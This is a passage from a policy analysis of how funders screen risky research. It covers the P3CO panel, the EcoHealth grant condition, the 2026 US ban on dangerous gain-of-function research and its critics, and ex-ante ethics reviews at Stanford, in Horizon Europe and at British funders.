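| 2019 | Influenza research and surveillance centers | Accounts differ | Risky part removed, rest funded |
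| 2024 | Not disclosed | Risky part unacceptable as proposed | Nothing funded |

The panel's small caseload includes all three effects that a screen can have: NIAID attached conditions to two projects, reshaped one and rejected one.

The two projects from 2018 had passed scientific review in 2013 and lost the money for their disputed experiments in 2014. The panel suggested changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and decided that no safer method would work as well. NIAID released the money in 2019, after the scientists had waited more than four years. GAO found that NIAID's terms for the awards matched the panel's advice and included extra reporting, but this doesn't establish how well the laboratories kept to the terms.

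Accounts of the 2019 project agree that the risky experiments were not funded, but they conflict on what the panel decided. According to ASPR, the panel found the risky part unacceptable as proposed, and NIAID recommended removing it. GAO reported in 2023 that the panel had found the proposal acceptable with more safeguards, and that NIH funded it only after the applicants had switched to methods the framework didn't cover. If GAO is right, NIH was more cautious than the panel. ASPR coordinated the panel and should know what it decided, but GAO was writing closer to the event and had interviewed the officials involved.

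ASPR does not describe the 2024 proposal because the department does not publish information about work it declines to fund. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the panel's firmest refusal prevented a serious danger or blocked a useful study.

### NIH's condition on the EcoHealth grant

In 2016, during the funding pause, NIH attached a safety condition to a five-year grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied the risk of coronaviruses spreading from bats to people. Some of the money went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. An advocacy group later sued NIH for its emails about the grant, and U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* quotes many of them. The group is strongly critical of NIH, but its description of the condition agrees with GAO's.

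In May 2016 EcoHealth sent NIH a progress report, a month late. EcoHealth disclosed in the report that the Wuhan researchers had already made two hybrid viruses from different bat coronaviruses. It proposed to test them and make others. NIH staff asked EcoHealth to explain why the pause should not apply. Peter Daszak, who led EcoHealth, replied that the hybrids were similar to the SARS virus but were not SARS, and that nobody had shown that the main parent virus could infect people. He promised that if a hybrid turned out to be more harmful, he would stop the experiments and tell NIH.

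The program officer sent this reply to more than a dozen colleagues on an informal committee that advised on which projects the pause covered. One member wrote that the SARS-like work was "technically not covered", and several others replied that they had no concerns. Another asked whether NIH needed to approve the Wuhan laboratory's safety arrangements, and her colleagues exchanged a few emails about the rules but did not pursue the question.

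On July 7 NIH told EcoHealth that the pause did not apply, but required the team to stop all the experiments and immediately notify NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee if a hybrid virus grew faster than its parent by more than a stated amount. Officials told GAO they chose growth as the warning sign because they had little data on how virulent or transmissible the new viruses were. The requirement closely matched the promise Daszak had already made.

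EcoHealth disclosed in its report for the fifth year of the grant that one hybrid had at times exceeded the limit in laboratory mice. NIH had required the team to stop and report at once if a hybrid exceeded the limit, and the health department concluded that the team had not done so. In 2024 the department suspended the grant, citing this failure and EcoHealth's poor oversight of the work in Wuhan. In 2025 it barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for at least five years, according to U.S. Right to Know.

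NIH had also supervised the grant badly. Fera (2023) reported in *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research* that the health department's inspector general called on the agency to improve its oversight of research with potential pandemic pathogens. NIH depended on progress reports to learn what an overseas laboratory was doing, so it relied on researchers to report dangerous results even though doing so would end their experiments. Its general grants policy referred to biosafety standards, but GAO found that the agency did not monitor whether grantees followed them.

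These experiments did not produce the virus that causes COVID-19, which is genetically too different from the viruses in the study. Daszak and Fauci both told Congress that the work did not meet the definition of gain-of-function research under the pause, but critics dispute this. The dispute does not affect the breach of the condition, which required EcoHealth to stop and report whether or not the pause applied.

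### Who decided what the panel saw

NIH never sent the EcoHealth grant to the P3CO panel, although the work continued after the panel began in 2017. NIH officials told GAO that the new bat viruses did not meet the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen because nobody had shown that they could infect humans. The officials also did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in people. This reasoning may have followed the rules, but the rules could let a newly discovered virus escape review because nobody knew how dangerous it was, even though an experiment that might find out needed review.

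Critics of P3CO argue that the panel saw few proposals because the institute that wanted to fund the research decided what to refer. The panel could not call in a proposal itself. Funding agencies had to refer research "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen, but the health department never defined the phrase. One expert told GAO that some people could take it to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. Officials at the department and the CDC agreed that a clearer definition would help.

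NIH officials replied that the criteria were already well defined and adequate. NIAID had nevertheless written its own guidance, which told staff to refer a proposal if in doubt. GAO took this as a sign that the department's wording was unclear. The guidance is also some evidence against the suspicion that NIAID was hiding proposals from the panel, since an institute trying to avoid review would have little reason to tell staff to refer doubtful cases. But GAO did not publish how many proposals NIAID's committee considered and did not refer, so it is hard to tell how staff applied the guidance.

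The NSABB criticized the definition, which its own 2016 advice had shaped. The board warned in its 2023 report, which a French-language website posted as *Rapport original du National Science Advisory Board for Biodefence des Etats Unis*, that too much emphasis on "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent pathogens could cause agencies to overlook risky research. It wanted the definition to include microbes that were only moderately transmissible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*.

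Defenders of P3CO could reply that the small caseload was intended. The board had identified a small subset of research in 2016, and the department built a panel for it. The CDC and the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that they did not typically fund such work, which helps explain why NIH made all the referrals.

A broader definition could also delay useful work. During the pandemic, the CDC did not put the COVID-19 virus on its list of tightly regulated microbes because officials feared that listing it would slow the response. Laboratories would have had to report every positive patient sample, and only registered laboratories with vetted staff could have done certain work on treatments. P3CO's exemptions for surveillance and vaccines avoided similar delays.

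Reviews of this kind commonly flag few proposals or manuscripts. In *Why has not there been more research of concern?*, Rappert (2014) collected figures from journals and funders. Journals of the American Society for Microbiology sent 3 of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review. The Nature Publishing Group identified possible misuse in 28 of 74,000 biological submissions between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none for that reason. Rappert, a social scientist, found the low numbers remarkable because the US government had spent billions of dollars more on biodefense research, much of it on the kind of work likely to cause concern. He thought they were due partly to how reviewers define and assess danger, and partly to how little they publish about their decisions.

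Either explanation fits P3CO's four cases. They cannot be compared directly with the 200 to 300 projects a year on DURC agents, because most of those projects would not create an enhanced pathogen and some continue for several years. Better evidence would be the number of applicants who removed risky work at NIAID's suggestion before the panel saw their proposals. If many did, the screen affected more proposals than the panel reviewed. Officials at ASPR and the CDC told GAO that they would support publishing totals for proposals that agencies reviewed and declined because of risk.

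The panel was also secretive. The department did not publish its members' names or qualifications, partly because staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. The department approved the two bird flu projects without announcing the decision, and the public learned of it from the journal *Science*. The department then confirmed the approvals but did not release the risk reviews, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*. In 2023 GAO asked for a clear standard for referrals and more information about the panel's expertise and how it used its criteria, but the department had provided neither by December 2025.

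### The 2024 policy

By then a research team could face separate rules for DURC, for enhanced pandemic pathogens and for the handling of regulated microbes. Congress had told the White House science office to establish a single policy on enhanced pathogens by December 29, 2023, according to the U.S. Code's *Federally-funded Research with Enhanced Pathogens of Pandemic Potential*. In May 2024 the office issued a policy meant to bring the DURC and P3CO reviews into a common framework. It covered risks to agriculture, food supplies and the economy as well as to public health and national security.

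Agencies had until May 2025 to write or update their guidance. That month, Executive Order 14292 required the science office to revise or replace the policy, and NIH paused the affected research in June. The replacement came in July 2026. The combined system therefore had little time to produce a caseload to compare with P3CO's.

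## Banning defined outcomes: the 2026 US policy and its critics

P3CO's reviewers could approve an experiment that would make a virus more dangerous if they thought the benefits justified it. The policy that replaced P3CO in July 2026 bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, even in an excellent laboratory with a good reason for doing it. A new review body is meant to examine doubtful proposals, mainly to confirm that they fall outside the ban.

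### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban can argue that the possible loss from some results is so large that no realistic benefit may leave enough margin for error. If an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, so the experiment would have to save more than 1,000 people on average to be worth doing. If the real chance is 1 in 1,000, it would have to save more than 10,000. Reviewers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about such a rare accident, and most of the people who would die had no say in the experiment.

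The benefits are also uncertain. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) reports that such research might or might not show which genetic changes would help a dangerous pathogen spread. The specialists GAO interviewed were evenly split over whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Critics of the research include microbiologists and experts in biosecurity and public health. One of their main fears, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, is that an experiment meant to prepare for a pandemic could accidentally start one.

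The other argument for a ban is that funders should not weigh the risks and benefits of research they want to fund. Under P3CO, the institute that wanted to fund the research decided which proposals the panel saw, and it referred few. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that under the new policy funding agencies can no longer evaluate their own work, 虎嗅网 reported. A rule about outcomes gives officials less room to conclude that a project they favor has large benefits. It can also cover newly discovered viruses of the kind that P3CO did not cover.

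A ban will block some good experiments. Supporters can accept that loss because other scientists may recover the lost knowledge later, but nobody can undo a pandemic. This reasoning is strongest for a short list of extreme results, such as recreating an extinct virus to which few people are immune. It weakens as the list grows to include experiments whose worst result would be limited or treatable.

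### Executive Order 14292

President Trump signed the White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* on May 5, 2025. In it, he accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. The 2024 policy was due to take effect the next day, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House science office had 120 days to produce a replacement.

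The office missed the deadline. In mid-September, Britschgi (2025) reported in the magazine *Reason* that biosafety advocates, initially optimistic, feared the administration was backing away from real restrictions. The replacement policy is dated July 20, 2026, and the government released it on July 28, more than ten months late. The Congressional Research Service (2025) pointed out that, until a replacement came, it was unclear whether the older rules still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

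The new policy keeps the order's seven outcomes but broadens the definition of the research it covers. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) reproduces the order's wording, which applied to research that would "seek or achieve" an outcome. The policy adds research with a substantial risk of achieving one. The order mentioned the susceptibility of human populations, and the policy adds animals and plants.

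### What the policy prohibits

A project must meet two conditions to fall under the ban. The first is that it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from reversed versions of life's molecules
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or making a vaccine against it less effective
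3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments in medicine or farming, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

The seventh would cover reconstructing the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, which a team led by an NIH scientist had done by 2012, according to 虎嗅网.

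The second condition is that the work could result in "significant negative societal consequences", the policy's phrase for severe damage from any cause, including information hazards (knowledge that is dangerous for others to have). A study could therefore meet this condition because of what the team would publish, even if the microbe never left the laboratory.

Many ordinary experiments meet the first condition. A student who grows bacteria in an antibiotic to see how resistance arises, for example, achieves the third outcome. The 2012 policy on dual-use research covered only 15 listed microbes and toxins, but the United States Government now defines a biological agent as any microbe, toxin or infectious material that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment. Whether the 2026 policy covers an experiment therefore depends almost entirely on how bad the consequences could be,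 and the policy sets no threshold in deaths or dollars.

The ban is less absolute than the case for it implies, because a footnote says officials should weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the possible harm to society. An official could therefore decide that a useful vaccine study is not DGOF research, and agencies could then fund it. This allows some valuable work, but it also brings back the weighing of benefits that the ban was supposed to replace.

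"Potential" DGOF research, which could produce one of the seven outcomes and have serious consequences, needs review but is not banned. The government explains that relevant experts should expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", so results that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not trigger review. In practice, a substantial risk leads to a ban and a smaller but real risk leads to review. The government gives no percentages, so two careful reviewers could agree that an outcome has a 5% chance and still disagree about whether the project is banned.

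The policy also prohibits funding for life-science research in countries of concern. It does not restrict purely computational work unless a foreign entity of concern takes part.

### One proposal, step by step

A hypothetical university team wants to learn how the tuberculosis (TB) bacterium could become resistant to a promising new antibiotic. The researchers plan to expose bacteria to the drug, collect the survivors and read their genes.

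Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must decide whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF research and attest to her conclusion in writing. She intends to produce drug resistance, which is on the policy's list of outcomes, so the project meets the first condition. She must then judge how severe the consequences could be. Other drugs would probably still cure anyone who caught the new strain, but she isn't certain, so she declares that the policy may cover the proposal.

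She then completes an initial risk-benefit analysis with a committee at her university. The committee must have at least five members who know enough biology to review the work and have no conflict of interest. A designated university official also certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate.

If the agency is considering funding the proposal, she and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to ensure that no DGOF research takes place. They might change the project at this step, for example by switching to a weakened laboratory strain or by studying resistant bacteria that doctors have already collected from patients.

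The agency sends the papers to the independent review body, whose members must cover fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to ethics and law enforcement. The body should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. For work that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security, officials can request a 30-day review if the benefits exceed the risks. The agency then makes its decision. It cannot fund potential DGOF research without this review, but the policy does not specify what happens if the agency disagrees with the recommendation.

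After an award, the university committee checks the project at least once a year. If a resistant strain unexpectedly began to spread more easily between laboratory animals, the work might meet the DGOF definition, and the team would have to stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. This requirement still depends on researchers reporting a result that would halt their own work, as NIH's condition on the EcoHealth grant did.

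She could instead have attested that the project was not covered. The agency is supposed to check her answer if it is considering funding the proposal, and the review body may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. If it audited the full 25%, a researcher who made one false attestation a year for three years would have about a 58% chance of being audited at least once. But the policy sets no minimum, so the real chance could be close to zero.

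The government can penalize a researcher or institution by revoking current federal funding and barring them from federal life-science money for up to five years. It can do this for deliberately false attestations, and also for failing to recognize and report DGOF research that nobody had expected. Declaring a harmless project delays it by several months, but failing to declare a dangerous one could end a researcher's career. A cautious researcher therefore has good reason to declare anything doubtful or choose another topic.

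| | P3CO, 2017–2024 | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Microbes covered | Enhanced microbes likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent | Any biological agent |
| Who identifies risky work | The funding agency | The applicant, the university and the funding agency, with possible audits |
| What the reviewers judge | Whether benefits justify risks, among other criteria | Whether the work stays outside the ban |
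| Reviewers' names | Secret | Disclosed |

Bhattacharya's remark about homework is therefore only partly right. An agency can no longer clear potential DGOF research by itself, and the review body must report on its recommendations every year. But the researcher and her university make the first judgment, and both want the grant. If they wrongly answer no and the agency agrees, an audit is the only routine way for the review body to find the mistake.

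### The suspensions of 2025

NIH began enforcing the executive order more than a year before the policy existed. It refused new applications for DGOF research from May 7, 2025. On June 18 it announced that it would end support for DGOF projects run by foreign entities in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight. It would suspend all other DGOF projects at least until the new policy took effect, and it would not consider exceptions. Grantees had 12 days to search their own work for projects NIH had missed.

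By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them on TB, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, TB and hepatitis C. The group also cited a letter to the White House, obtained by *Science*, in which Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, identified another 172 awards for possible suspension.

Memoli had overruled the staff who drew up the list. NIH gave its account in a post on X, which appears in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The director's office had asked NIAID to identify projects that could fall under the definition. NIAID's staff did so, but then cut the list to the projects they judged to be DGOF research. NIH called this inappropriate. Memoli ordered them to submit every project they had identified for a temporary pause, because a final decision on each would come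 later, under the new policy.

The Treatment Action Group relied on a *Washington Post* report that described the same events less favorably. The report said Memoli added nearly a dozen TB studies that NIH reviewers had judged safe. The group argued that all the suspended awards had already passed scientific review and complied with biohazard rules, so stopping them cast doubt on the scientific integrity of the process.

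The official texts give each side some support. NIH's June notice suspended projects "meeting the definition" of DGOF research, and staff had to apply that definition to know which projects met it. But the July 2026 policy describes the order as having suspended potential DGOF research, which is closer to Memoli's reading. Leaders who thought NIAID had been too lenient for years would also have been reluctant to let it decide which of its own grants to spare. That concern justifies having someone else check the staff's decisions, but not ignoring what they found. NIH could have paused the disputed studies for a few weeks while outside scientists reviewed them.

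The pause was meant to be temporary but lasted more than a year. When the policy came out in July 2026, 40 projects were still on hold, about half of them on TB, according to 虎嗅网. Some of the others studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using pathogens directly. NIH had also suspended at least several more studies after the first group.

Within three months, the order had stopped about ten times as many projects as the P3CO panel reviewed in seven years. A screen can change funding decisions on that scale if senior officials insist on it. But the notices do not explain what danger any project posed, so the number of projects stopped is poor evidence of how much harm NIH prevented.

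### The scientific case against a broad ban

TB is the opponents' best example. It is the deadliest disease caused by a single infectious agent, killing about 1.3 million people a year and making more than 10 million ill, by the Treatment Action Group's figures. But it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a sudden, dangerous epidemic.

Twelve of the 22 suspended TB awards fell under the outcome on resistance to treatment. Most of the suspended studies used common methods to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, while others aimed to weaken the bacterium. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) told Bhattacharya in a letter on behalf of 40 organizations that NIH had stopped experiments that TB researchers had done safely for more than 40 years.

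A defender of the pause could argue that TB is treatable only while the drugs work, and that a laboratory strain resistant to several of them would be dangerous. That is a reason to examine which drugs a study involves and how many others would still work, but a poor reason to halt TB research by category. The executive order already covered only projects that could have "significant societal consequences", and these studies still ended up on the list.

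Opponents also object that researchers can't know what the rules forbid. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* warned that the order's terms were broad enough to stop a high school biology class. This is an exaggeration, since a class is unlikely to have significant consequences for society, but the list of outcomes does exclude very little. Allen Segal, the microbiology society's chief strategy officer, found the July 2026 policy's treatment of risks and benefits too broad and possibly confusing, according to 虎嗅网.

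Clearer wording would solve only part of the problem. Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins immunologist, pointed out that researchers may not be able to predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The policy still requires a signed prediction before the work starts and allows penalties for failing to recognize an unexpected result. Gronvall and others fear that scientists will therefore avoid useful research that carries almost no risk. ASM warned that the suspensions could drive researchers out of whole fields, although its letter contains no figures on departures or abandoned projects.

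At worst, the policy could leave the US less prepared for a natural outbreak. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, said in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that ending the funding completely undermines the main defense against new diseases. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Segal said he would rather spend money on better facilities and training than risk prohibiting research on how to detect, prevent and treat illness. Gronvall thinks the administration is betting that no major epidemic will arrive during its term.

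The government answers that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products and countermeasures. But vaccine developers use earlier research on how a pathogen spreads and escapes immunity, and a scientist doing that research may not know which vaccine it will lead to. The footnote on countermeasures would help such a study only if officials were willing to count a distant and uncertain benefit.

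The arithmetic used to support a ban can also be used against it. Suppose a natural pandemic will kill 10 million people, and a prohibited study would have had a 1 in 100 chance of reducing deaths by 1%. Prohibiting the study would cause 1,000 more deaths on average, the same as the expected loss from the laboratory accident in the earlier example. Both sets of numbers are invented, and small changes to them would determine whether the ban saves lives overall. A ban spares officials from estimating these quantities for each project, but whoever writes the definition still has to make a rough estimate for thousands of projects together. A single estimate is easier to defend for the recreation of extinct viruses than for every study of drug resistance.

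Not everyone in the field opposed the policy. Vangie Dennis, a nurse and consultant in South Carolina, told Infection Control Today that it reflected an effort to reduce risk while continuing to support research. Another consultant, Brenna Doran, asked what specific gap a new oversight committee would fill. One possible gap is the P3CO panel's dependence on referrals, which could leave proposals unreviewed if no one refers them.

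### Critics who wanted tighter rules

Some critics had spent years asking for stricter controls. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, has long argued that gain-of-function research could cause a pandemic. In *Stricter rules on risky research welcomed*, published by the Harvard Chan School while he worked there, he endorsed several aims of the 2025 order: stricter enforcement, more transparency, a clearer scope and an effort to include privately funded research. He said he would have been "95% supportive" if the Bush or Biden administration had written it, but he worried about how an administration that was cutting health agencies and research would carry it out.

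The finished policy did not settle his doubts. By then at Stanford, he said its possible effects ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The same text could produce either result. A strict official could treat any new drug resistance in a human pathogen as a threat to public health and ban the study, while a lenient one could decide that the consequences were not significant, or that a possible vaccine outweighed them, and never send the proposal to the review body.

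NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, took a similar view in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*. It welcomed some of the order's steps against misuse but warned that the order threatened research essential to pandemic preparedness.

Objections from people who favor tighter rules deserve particular weight, because a wish to protect gain-of-function research cannot explain them. Agencies could partly meet these objections without changing the policy. Applicants would learn far more from guidance with worked examples, such as which TB experiments are allowed and which are not, than from the present definitions.

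### The position in December 2026

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of biology societies, reports that agencies had 90 days to establish the review body and 120 days to publish such guidance. Those periods ended on October 26 and November 25 if counted from the policy's release on July 28, or about a week earlier if counted from the date printed on the policy. The policy is inconsistent about the deadline for the guidance, since its opening section allows 180 days, which would run into January 2027.

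No announcement of the review body's creation or members, and no guidance from NIH, had come to light by December 5, 2026. Either may have existed without publicity, but another delay would not be surprising, because the science office had already missed the order's original deadline by most of a year. In August, NIH did publish a draft policy on laboratory safety, *Request for Comment* (2026), and took comments until October 19. That draft would replace NIH's rules on genetic engineering with broader ones on biological hazards, but it is separate from the gain-of-function guidance that applicants were waiting for.

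NIH said in July that it would lift the suspension and process the suspended projects under the new policy once the missing guidance and review body were both in place. There was no later report that any had resumed, so the first had probably been on hold for about 17 months. Lifting the suspension would only allow a project to enter the review process, and reviewers might still find that it falls under the ban.

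A university must also have its own committee and procedures before it can send an agency a proposal for potential DGOF research, and universities had until January 2027 to set these up. So in December 2026, the TB team in the example might have had a finished application but nobody ready to review it.

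## Making applicants examine the consequences: Stanford, Europe and the UK

Under the 2026 US policy, applicants sign an attestation about dangerous research and risk penalties if it is wrong. Stanford University, the European Commission and several British funders also ask applicants what harm their work could do, but mainly to get them to improve their proposals. These funders expect to refuse very few.

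Supporters of this approach point out that applicants know the work best. They chose the method, the data and the partners, and they can often suggest a safer alternative that an outsider would miss. Changes are also easiest to make before funding begins. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the process they designed at Stanford and argue that researchers should consider ethics before settling such choices. One researcher they interviewed had already collected the data when reviewers commented on how to collect it, so it was too late to change anything.

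Because almost every researcher needs money at the start of a project, a funder can also reach those who would never volunteer for an ethics discussion. Checklists and drop-in sessions attract people who already care about the subject, and conferences that require authors to discuss harm do so only when the work is finished.

Finally, applicants may be more candid if they can admit a danger without losing the grant. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, promises in its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* that declaring a risk "will not prejudice funding decisions". It will fund the work if the safeguards and oversight are good enough. The approach therefore suits projects whose risks a better design could reduce, but it is less useful when the goal itself is dangerous, such as recreating an extinct virus.

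### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Since 2020, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research across the university, has withheld grant money until applicants complete an Ethics and Society Review (ESR). The review covers harm to society, which institutional review boards leave out. It works as follows:

1. Applicants submit a statement with their proposal, about a page long for a small grant. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then explain what principles researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and how their own design applies them.
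2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and sends the ones it would like to fund to the ESR panel, which consists of professors from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology.
3. At least two panelists read each proposal, score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying ones.
4. The panel clears some proposals immediately and asks the other applicants to respond to its comments, sometimes in several rounds.
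5. The panel recommends whether to fund the project, and HAI makes the final decision.

Applicants must consider what would happen if someone else built on their work, or if a company they don't control copied it. They therefore have to assume that the project succeeds.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked the applicants for all 6 large grants and 10 of the seed grants to respond, or 39% of the total. It eventually supported all 41 proposals, although at least one panelist had wanted to veto several.

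Bernstein and colleagues counted the kinds of harm that came up in the 35 seed proposals. These were the most common:

| Concern | Raised by applicants | Added by panelists |
|---|---|---|
| Data, participants or users who do not represent everyone affected | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an institutional review board, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Leaving affected people out of design and deployment | 13 | 8 |
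| Dual use, such as mass surveillance by an authoritarian government | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society, such as job losses | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Panelists raised at least one new issue for 26 of the 35 projects. Applicants had evidently missed some of the ways their methods could affect other people, even though they may know those methods best.

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a submission to the National Science Foundation by people who run the review. Bias came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Misuse came up in a much larger share of projects than in the first year. This may be because AI projects had changed, but the ESR had also begun listing common risks in its instructions, which would prompt applicants to mention them. According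 to the submission, the panel tells the funder when a project's benefits do not outweigh its risks, but the document gives no count of these cases.

### A tutoring system and a stress sensor

One of the large grants was for AI tutoring systems that researchers would test online and in schools. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers, and whether the data would include students from varied backgrounds. It also worried that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged over the long term might learn to concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out, who are often poorer.

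The team replied that, according to existing research, teachers were among the workers least likely to lose their jobs to AI. But it agreed to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present. A specialist in inclusive education would lead the work on representation, and the team would test whether the system worked for different groups of students. It would also consult experts on educational equity about the dropout problem, which it already planned to study. The panel then approved the project. The commitment to having a teacher present is the clearest change to the design, because a classroom without a teacher would need a different product.

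The panel got less from a team developing a sensor to measure stress at work. The applicants recognized that oppressive employers and governments could use it to monitor people, but promised only to take privacy and users' control seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, they explained how they would protect the study's data but did not address what might happen once a company sold the sensor. They eventually agreed to describe the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel considered this proportionate to the risk. Describing the features might influence other engineers, but it would not prevent an employer from buying a sensor without them.

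### The European Commission's ethics appraisal

The European Commission asks similar questions on a much larger scale in Horizon Europe, the European Union's research program for 2021 to 2027. Applicants first complete a table of yes-or-no questions about matters such as human subjects, personal data, animals, AI, work outside the EU, and potential misuse of the results. Anyone who answers yes to any of them must write a self-assessment, which by law must identify the foreseeable ethical issues in the project's aims, methods and likely impact. Each of the self-assessment's two sections can be up to 5,000 characters long, according to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026).

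Two ethics experts then screen the proposal (European Commission, 2022). If they find serious or complex issues, at least four outside experts carry out a fuller assessment. These experts can clear the proposal, clear it with conditions or ask for more information. They can declare it unacceptable only after a second assessment, which *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026) describes as reserved for exceptional cases.

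The Commission checks for different kinds of misuse in two separate reviews. A security screening covers results that criminals or terrorists could adapt, including knowledge useful for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The ethics experts handle other misuse, such as surveillance technology that could restrict civil liberties. Someone answering Matheny's questions at IARPA could easily have missed that kind of harm.

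Any conditions the experts set become obligations in the grant agreement, such as appointing an independent ethics advisor who reports to the funder. Even when the experts set no conditions, the applicant's self-assessment becomes part of the contract, according to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2023). A team is then legally bound to provide any safeguard it promised, and the Commission can check during the project whether it has done so.

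### Counting flags, conditions and refusals

The most detailed European figures come from the previous program, Horizon 2020. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) covers 8,482 proposals that the Commission ranked for funding between 2016 and 2019. The proposals were for research fellowships, doctoral training networks and European Research Council grants. Experts attached conditions to 4,936 of them (58%). Applicants had identified about 8,000 ethical issues in those proposals, and the experts found about 18,300.

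The study describes refusals on ethical grounds as very rare but gives no number. Its data also leave out the fellowship and training proposals that went to the Commission's ethics staff for full assessment, where a refusal was most likely.

Conditions became much less common under Horizon Europe. The Commission reported in 2023 that 57% of eligible proposals raised at least one ethical issue, but that experts had attached conditions to only 10% of signed projects. Under Horizon 2020, experts would have written a specific requirement for an ordinary issue. They now flag it and leave the team to deal with it under existing law, so the drop doesn't mean that the research had become less worrying. The 10% figure covers only signed projects, so it excludes any proposal that the Commission refused.

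Most of these flags also have little to do with the harm that successful research could do. The most common issues in Horizon 2020 were human subjects, personal data, animals and countries outside the EU, which mostly concern how researchers conduct a study. Applicants and experts rarely identified misuse or military use. So although the Commission often intervened, the 58% figure doesn't show that it often found a dangerous result.

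The Commission also let many teams meet their conditions after signing the grant agreement. More than 99% of conditions for the fellowships and training networks fell due after signing, compared with 26% for the European Research Council grants. The delay matters little for a missing permit, but if a condition calls for a different method, the team loses much of the advantage of making changes before the project starts.

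### The misuse question on British application forms

In September 2005, three large funders of British biomedical research adopted a joint policy on the misuse of research. They were the Wellcome Trust, a charity, and two public bodies, the Medical Research Council (MRC) and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC). Bombers had attacked London that July, and Times Higher Education's *Research to be terror checked* (2005) cited the publication's earlier reporting that university scientists were unaware of the terrorist threats their work might create. According to BioWorld, the funders also hoped to avoid government regulation by regulating themselves.

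Carr (2006) set out the changes in *Managing risks of research misuse associated with grant funding activities*, on behalf of the three organizations, which had consulted 32 members of their committees. The organizations added a question about misuse to application forms and told the scientists who review proposals to consider it. They also gave funding committees a procedure for handling concerns and revised their guidelines on good research practice.

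*Managing Risks of Research Misuse* (2015), a later version from BBSRC, MRC and the Wellcome Trust, also required researchers to report new risks that appeared during a project. The funders would not fund a proposal with a serious risk that they could not resolve with the researchers and their institution, though they expected such cases to be "extremely rare".

Carr said the funders would monitor the new procedures, but neither his presentation nor the 2015 statement reports how many applicants declared a risk, how many proposals reviewers questioned or how many were refused. The prediction that refusals would be rare is therefore hard to check. Low numbers could mean that few projects were dangerous, or that applicants and reviewers did not recognize the ones that were. The funders warned in the 2015 statement that misuse can be extremely difficult to identify when someone applies.

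The funders had modest aims for the question. Colin Blakemore, who then ran the MRC, acknowledged that the measures alone could not deter a committed terrorist and described them as a way to raise awareness and reduce risks.

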